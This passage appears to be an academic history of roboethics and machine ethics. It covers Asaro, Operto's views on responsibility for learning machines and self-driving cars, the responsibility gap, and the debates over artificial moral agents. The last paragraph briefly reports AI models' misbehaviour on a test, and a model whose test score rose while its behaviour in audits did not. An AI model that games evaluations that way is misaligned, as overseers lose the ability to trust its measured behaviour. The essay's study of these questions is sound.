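Much of what Wallach and Allen call operational morality was already familiar to engineers. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, which uses Wallach's term, describes sensitivity to moral implications in limited contexts as an extension of engineers' usual concern with safe control mechanisms. Veruggio's 2010 description of "Robot-Ethics" as the study of safety and security procedures fits operational morality almost exactly. Parts of the Roadmap also fit, such as the recommendation that operators should be able to limit a humanoid's autonomy. Roboethics covers the designer's duty to provide that control, which is itself a feature of the robot.

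In a closed setting, the editorial's built-in code may be only operational morality. A factory arm that stops when someone opens its cage needs no moral reasoning. But the editorial called for a code able to guarantee acceptable behaviour "in all situations" where a robot interacts with people. No designer can list all the situations that might arise in a family kitchen, so the robot would need functional morality, the ability to recognise some of the morally important ones itself.

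The roboethicists asked for a guarantee, which was more than the machine ethicists had promised. The Andersons conceded that a machine's ethics cannot be more complete than accepted ethical theory, which still leaves some disputes unresolved. Allen said that very little work had been done on giving machines the necessary ethical sensitivity.

### Asaro's case for one framework

In December 2006, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued against dividing the subject. His paper, *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro 2006), appeared in the same journal issue as Veruggio and Operto's joint article. He distinguished the ethics of people who act through robots, the ethical systems that designers build into robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He considered them aspects of the single problem of how to distribute responsibility and regulate behaviour when people and robots act together.

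Asaro began with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. It might obey its owner, the more powerful person, or the one making the more ethical request. A designer has chosen either the robot's scheme for deciding or the method by which it learned one. It is hard to evaluate the designer's conduct without also evaluating that scheme and whose interests it serves. Asaro therefore wanted to study the whole "socio-technical system", meaning the robot together with the people and institutions around it.

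He also rejected a simple division between moral agents and everything else. Children have some moral agency without full responsibility, and he thought robots might move along a similar continuum. At first a robot would merely make decisions with moral consequences, much as a roll of dice can. Later it might apply ethical principles that humans had built in, and then learn new ones. Even then it would fall short of full moral agency, which might require it to be conscious or able to evaluate its own ethics.

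Asaro recommended starting from law, which already assigns responsibility to corporations and to manufacturers of dangerous products, rather than waiting for philosophers to agree on where that threshold lies. When a company sells an automated driver, for instance, the system's designers take over responsibility that the human driver used to bear. Asaro's first priority was to prevent harm, and he warned that people might call robots moral agents too early and so avoid responsibility for what they do through robots.

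Under this proposal, people remain responsible, which is what Veruggio and Operto cared about most, and that responsibility includes designing a robot's rules. The drawback is that it broadens the subject by bringing back the question of how people should treat robots, which the Roadmap's contributors had postponed as premature. A group trying to give working engineers practical advice had some reason to prefer a narrower subject.

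### A division without much debate

Despite this common ground, direct replies between the two camps are hard to find. Allen came close in 2010, when he discussed the worry that calling machines "agents" helps people abdicate responsibility for their technology. He took the worry seriously, but suggested that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might make users more wary of overestimating machines. He offered no evidence for this, and a buyer might just as easily find the phrase reassuring. Allen did not name anyone who held the worry, nor did Veruggio, who described his "two schools" in the same booklet, name anyone in the other school.

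Judging by the accounts of them, the founders' handbook chapters did not start an argument. Okamoto describes the 2008 chapter as guidelines on the ethical problems that accompany robotics. In the abstract of the 2016 version, Veruggio, Operto and George Bekey mention a "sometimes even fierce debate" about robotics in society, but no opposing programme. Wallach and Allen listed Veruggio's word "roboethics" as one of several names for the effort to develop artificial moral agents, although he had excluded that effort from its meaning.

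Roboethics and machine ethics came closest to meeting in the 2011 special issue. It included an article on machine ethics by Thomas Powers, who had earlier written in the Andersons' journal issue about whether a machine could follow Kant's ethics. Powers now proposed developing machine ethics in small steps, so that engineering and ethical approval could proceed together. His proposal was an alternative to finishing the human ethics first, and the editors published it without a rebuttal.

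Roboethics and machine ethics separated mainly through their definitions, and outsiders did much of the classifying. Okamoto contrasted an ethics of robotics with a robotics of ethics. The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* puts Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article in its section on robot ethics, next to Asaro's argument for treating the subject as a whole. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü placed the two founders of roboethics in "Robotic Ethics", which they described as a field that uses both machine ethics and engineering ethics. By Veruggio's own definition, he and Operto belonged with the engineering ethicists.

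## Operto on responsibility for machines that learn, 2011 to 2026

In *Ethics in Advanced Robotics*, Operto (2011) considered what happens to responsibility when engineers cannot foresee roughly what their machines will do, as engineering ethics usually assumes they can. She wrote the article alone, for the special issue that Veruggio co-edited. At the time, service robots were moving in among people and ending the "robot segregation era".

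### Two senses of responsibility

Responsibility can refer to who caused an action and its effects, or to the motives on which people act after assessing the consequences. Operto tied the first sense to consequentialism and the second to Kant's ethics of duty, although Kant did not make the rightness of an act depend on its results. After the scalding in the kitchen, an investigator using the first sense would trace the burn back to a sensor, a line of code or an untested prototype. An investigator using the second would ask whether the designers had thought at all about children running.

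Operto denied that a job description could limit either kind of responsibility. Engineers had once dealt with engineering and soldiers had obeyed orders, and each group left the rest to others. She thought the Second World War had discredited this division. Her examples were the debate after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the trial of Adolf Eichmann, whose defence was that he had followed orders and had not known the whole plan. The roboticists at Sanremo who saw their work as strictly technical relied on a far milder form of the same division.

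But she also saw that blaming individuals has limits. In a complex technological society, people's actions can have effects that are very hard to estimate and may even be the opposite of what they intended. She drew on the sociologist Edgar Morin's idea of an "ecology of action", in which an action combines with its surroundings and with other people's reactions, making its result unpredictable. She called this a "vacancy in the attribution of individual responsibility".

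One response Operto reported came from René von Schomberg, a specialist in science and technology studies. He proposed that scientists, politicians and others should pool their knowledge and assess its quality before a technology is in use, instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards. For the kitchen robot, roboticists might consult burns doctors and people who study how toddlers move. This makes foresight a duty, so a manufacturer that never asked about children could not plead ignorance. The proposal doesn't settle who is responsible for harm that nobody foresaw despite a careful assessment.

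Operto also quoted Abbe Mowshowitz, an expert in computer ethics, who warned against blaming technology for human failures. Mowshowitz argued that belief in "autonomous technology" persuades people that they cannot make significant choices and draws attention away from those who hold power. The warning matters most where effects are unpredictable, because blaming the machine sounds most plausible there. However, it does not identify who is responsible.

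### Two descriptions of machine ethics

In a 2018 article, Operto applied these ideas to self-driving cars. Its English abstract describes the second level of her roboethics, machine ethics, as the code of conduct that designers build into a robot. The Italian text instead describes this level as operating norms that "designers, programmers and users" of robots should follow.

This may be a slip, since "operating norms" would suit a machine better, but the rest of the article fits the Italian wording better. Operto proposes no rules for a car's software. She also objects that many people have taken "roboethics" to mean a learning robot's ability to pick the most ethical option, or even to develop a better ethics than humans have because it has no passions. She accepted machine ethics in principle but did not use it in her main case study.

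### Why she thought the trolley problem misleads

Operto describes a version of the trolley problem in which a tram cannot brake and its operator can only choose between a track with an elderly person on it and a track with two children. In the updated version, a self-driving car makes the choice according to its programming. Operto thought the puzzle might interest philosophy students but could confuse the discussion of real cars.

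Operto mainly objects that the trolley problem gives self-driving cars abilities they lack. She cites Gill Pratt, then head of Toyota's research institute, who said that machines are extraordinarily good at staying alert while humans are better at handling difficult traffic. The trolley problem instead assumes a car that perceives a sudden emergency perfectly and reasons its way through it. Operto traces this idea to a "robotic ideology" of old myths about artificial beings, which she compares to the alchemy that still influenced chemistry in the eighteenth century. She adds that the idea contradicts everyday experience of digital machines, which have bugs and break down when people most need them.

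The puzzle also leaves out the decisions that matter most, which people make before any driver faces an emergency. Operto compares the case of ordinary cars. A passenger in a crash at 80 km/h is 20 times as likely to die as one in a crash at 30 km/h, yet manufacturers kept raising the power of their vehicles. She asks who decided that speed was worth so many lives, and how people came to put a price on the deaths through insurance.

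These points count more against the popular version of the trolley problem, in which the car "decides", than against using the problem to examine programmers' decisions. A car's software has to determine how much room to leave a cyclist when moving over would bring the car closer to oncoming traffic, which divides risk between people even in ordinary driving. In an interview with Weng (2017), published in *Quest for Roboethics*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro said that a dilemma facing a machine becomes "our dilemma" as soon as humans set its rules. Read this way, the trolley problem concerns the human responsibility that Operto wanted to discuss.

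### The choices she put in its place

Operto wanted carmakers to disclose what she called the "metaethics" of their designs. She mostly used the word for the unstated value judgements behind a technical decision, though she also quoted a definition in the philosophers' sense, which covers questions about the nature of morality, such as whether moral facts exist. She cited a precedent from 2016, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a 15-point directive on autonomous vehicles that included a request for transparency about ethical decisions.

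The first of these decisions is how much autonomy to give the car. On the scale regulators use, a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, and in 2018 no manufacturer sold one. Operto argued that higher levels depend on machine learning, and that engineers cannot always reconstruct why a learning system behaved as it did. Because this leaves responsibility uncertain after an accident, she concluded that manufacturers should choose a level of autonomy that keeps the passengers safe. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads, but only within limited areas, a restriction of the kind her argument supports.

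Her conclusion mentions only passengers, although she notes in the same article that an Uber vehicle killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018, the first pedestrian to die in such an accident. A level of autonomy that is safe for passengers may still be too high to be safe for pedestrians.

Operto quotes Pratt, who wondered whether society would accept cars 10 per cent more reliable than human drivers or would insist on ten times, and who doubted that engineers should be the ones to decide. If human drivers in a country killed 1,000 people a year and deaths fell in proportion, the first kind of car would reduce deaths to 900 and the second to 100. Waiting for the second kind while the first was available would therefore mean 100 more deaths a year than adopting the first. Pratt nevertheless advised caution until society had decided. Operto gives no figure of her own and says only that the question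 needs complex analysis.

She is more definite about advertising, saying that manufacturers should not promise unsafe performance, even through images. In her view, they advertised level 3 or 4 automation when their cars were still far from it. This matters because of what she calls, following an expert, the "over-trusting autonomy paradox". People stop expecting a system to fail when they have rarely seen it fail, much as air crashes shock a public that has grown used to deaths on the road. A driver who trusts the car this way may not be watching when they need to take over.

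Operto also thought the word "autonomous" was misleading for cars that depend on outside networks, and preferred "connected autonomous vehicles". Such a car exchanges data with its manufacturer, road infrastructure, other vehicles and the passenger's phone, and monitors the passenger throughout the journey. She asked whether companies would sell the resulting profile or use it to raise insurance premiums. The connections also make blame harder to assign, since a crash might begin with bad data from an operator the passenger has never heard of.

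Her last question is who has final control when a person and a car drive together. Humans should presumably have it if they handle the unexpected better, but a driver who trusts the car too much may be looking at a phone. Operto does not resolve this, and ends by asking what manufacturers will choose and who will control whom.

### The responsibility gap

The strongest objection to Operto's position starts from a problem she reports herself. According to her, the Roadmap's editors and the partners in a European project called Ethicbots concluded that designers, manufacturers and users could not predict precisely what a learning robot would do in a changeable human environment. Such a robot works from stored patterns that match situations to responses, and adds to them from what it encounters in use. Nobody can supply a pattern for every situation, so the robot generalises statistically and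 its responses are only approximately right.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued from the same premise that there is a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that no human could foresee or control well enough to be fairly blamed for. Billard and Kahn (2011), in *The ethical landscape of robotics*, set out the reasoning. A machine that learns departs from its original program, so the programmer cannot test everything it might do. It would be unfair to blame the programmer for an action that nobody could have foreseen, unless the machine was built to harm people. Matthias proposed insurance to share the costs among the people involved.

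Billard and Kahn also report two replies. Marino and Tamburrini denied that engineers escape responsibility merely because they lack complete control. Parents can be liable for damage done by a child they failed to supervise, even when no clear causal chain links them to it. Tamburrini had also co-written the study of machine learning that Operto cites for her claim about unpredictability, and evidently did not think unpredictability excused anyone. Asaro, who wanted to start from existing law, noted that under civil law a manufacturer can be at fault for failing to warn of a known danger or failing to recognise one that was easily foreseeable.

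Operto's 2018 article does not mention Matthias, but her proposals for transparency about design decisions, informed consent and limits on autonomy amount to an answer to him. Suppose a learning car hits a pedestrian at dusk because it took her for a shadow. Nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, but the manufacturer could have predicted that the car would make some mistakes in poor light. It could have disclosed the weakness, warned buyers and restricted the car to daylight. If it did none of these things, it is to blame for those earlier choices, which were fully under its control.

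This closes much of the gap, because many supposedly unforeseeable accidents belong to a foreseeable type. But the manufacturer might do everything Operto asks and the car might still kill someone in bright sunshine, for reasons no engineer can reconstruct. Transparency about the company's decisions does not explain the car's internal processing. Consent is an even weaker answer, because the pedestrian never accepted the risk, even if the buyer did.

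The 2025 road map by Araiza-Illan and colleagues uses Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's distinction between four responsibility gaps, which helps to identify what remains unresolved. The last column of the table below applies Operto's proposals to these gaps, which she did not do herself.

| Gap | What is missing | What Operto's proposals achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | Developers and users who recognise their duties and act on them | Most, since this is the main aim of roboethics |
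| Public accountability | Explanations that citizens can demand from institutions | Some, if makers publish their value judgements |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain and justify what the machine did | Some, since makers can explain the design but not always the action |
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Little, if everyone took proper care |

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, where Operto's answer is weakest. She could reply that accidents without a culprit already happen, as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. That seems right for rare failures, but it is less comforting if companies sell millions of machines knowing that a few will kill people in ways nobody can explain.

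### The UK principles of robotics

A British group reached a similar position on responsibility. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published five rules that people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science had drafted at a meeting in 2010. The rules address those who design, sell and use robots, and the second begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". The group rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because those laws address robots as if they were people. One member, Alan Winfield, had introduced the rules in *New Scientist* in 2011 under the title "Roboethics – for humans".

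Boden and colleagues go further than Operto on how to find the person responsible for a robot. They suggest a licence and register for robots like the British register of car keepers, or a searchable online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. Someone hurt by a robot in a hospital corridor would then know whom to contact first. The designer and user could still share liability if, for example, a design fault and the user's modification together caused the accident. The group did not intend its rules as hard-and-fast laws, but a British standard on the ethical design of robots later incorporated them.

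The group is less thorough on learning machines. It notes that designers may have to think ahead because robots can adapt, and that users may make robots do things the designers did not foresee. It then asserts that if a robot breaks the law, one or more humans will always be legally and morally responsible. Legislators can ensure that someone is always legally responsible by assigning liability to whoever is on the register, but being on the register does not make that person morally blameworthy. Operto's account is less tidy but more candid, because she admits that prediction fails and treats the resulting uncertainty as a reason to limit robots' autonomy.

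### The 2019 dispute over artificial moral agents

If people remain responsible in any case, why build moral reasoning into machines? Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) and found none of them convincing. Machine ethicists had said that such machines were inevitable, would prevent harm, earn public trust, be harder to misuse and teach people about morality, and might reason better than humans. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that machine ethicists must justify artificial moral agents before anyone develops them for sale.

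Their argument about harm is closest to Operto's concerns. A machine that could hurt people needs to be safe, but it does not necessarily need to reason morally, because engineers can restrict what it does and where it operates. For the car at dusk, this would mean keeping it off the road in poor light, as Operto's argument also suggests.

Adam Poulsen, Michael and Susan Anderson and five others replied the same year in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Each gave a separate opinion on the six reasons, and they disagreed about several. They agreed only that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value. That is compatible with much of the critique, whose practical demand concerned commercial products rather than research.

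The dispute is also partly about the definition of an artificial moral agent. Poulsen and colleagues include even machines simply built to avoid unethical results, so a car that reliably brakes for pedestrians qualifies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would just call it a safe car. The substantive disagreement is about machines that must weigh one person's interests against another's in situations nobody listed in advance. Restricting where these machines operate makes such situations rarer, but a car in city traffic will still encounter them.

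Winfield was among those who signed the reply. He had helped write the rule that humans are the responsible agents, and evidently saw no contradiction between that rule and studying machines that follow ethical principles.

### The 2025 road map

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* grew out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Its contributors included Thomas Powers, who had written on machine ethics for the 2011 special issue. In it, Araiza-Illan and colleagues hold humans morally responsible, but allow that a robot can be *causally* responsible for what it does, as a falling branch is for a broken window.

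They are less sure than the British group that robots are simply tools. They place autonomous robots in a "gray area" between human agents and mere tools, and list the moral agency of robots among the questions that deserve more attention. So the premise of the founders of roboethics, that robots are tools, is still under discussion, even among people who accept their conclusion about responsibility.

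Their most useful addition to Operto's argument is an example about prediction. One navigation system works 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures, so a car using it relies on a wrong position, without warning, 1 per cent of the time. A second system works only 90 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its failures. Its undetected failures occur 0.1 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 10 per cent), so it misleads the car a tenth as often as the first system even though it fails ten times as often.

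Designers who cannot predict each error can therefore still build a machine that detects when it is unreliable and slows down or stops. This narrows the gap in a way that transparency towards buyers cannot, and it protects pedestrians as well as passengers. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add that a leading research publication would be much more likely to accept the first system. Responsibility for learning machines thus extends to the reviewers and editors who decide which results to publish.

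### The Roadmap's judgement and present practice

Developers now routinely train AI models to follow values, which the Roadmap's contributors set aside as premature in 2006, when they were looking ten years ahead. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, reasoning that capable models need judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Operto died that same month, and the comparison with the Roadmap is not hers. These are language models rather than robots, and they came after the ten-year period, so they do not refute the forecast. They do undermine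 the reason behind it, because developers did not have to settle whether a machine could be conscious before training it to follow values. The founders were right, however, that people would have to choose the values. It also remains difficult to predict how a model will behave. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.
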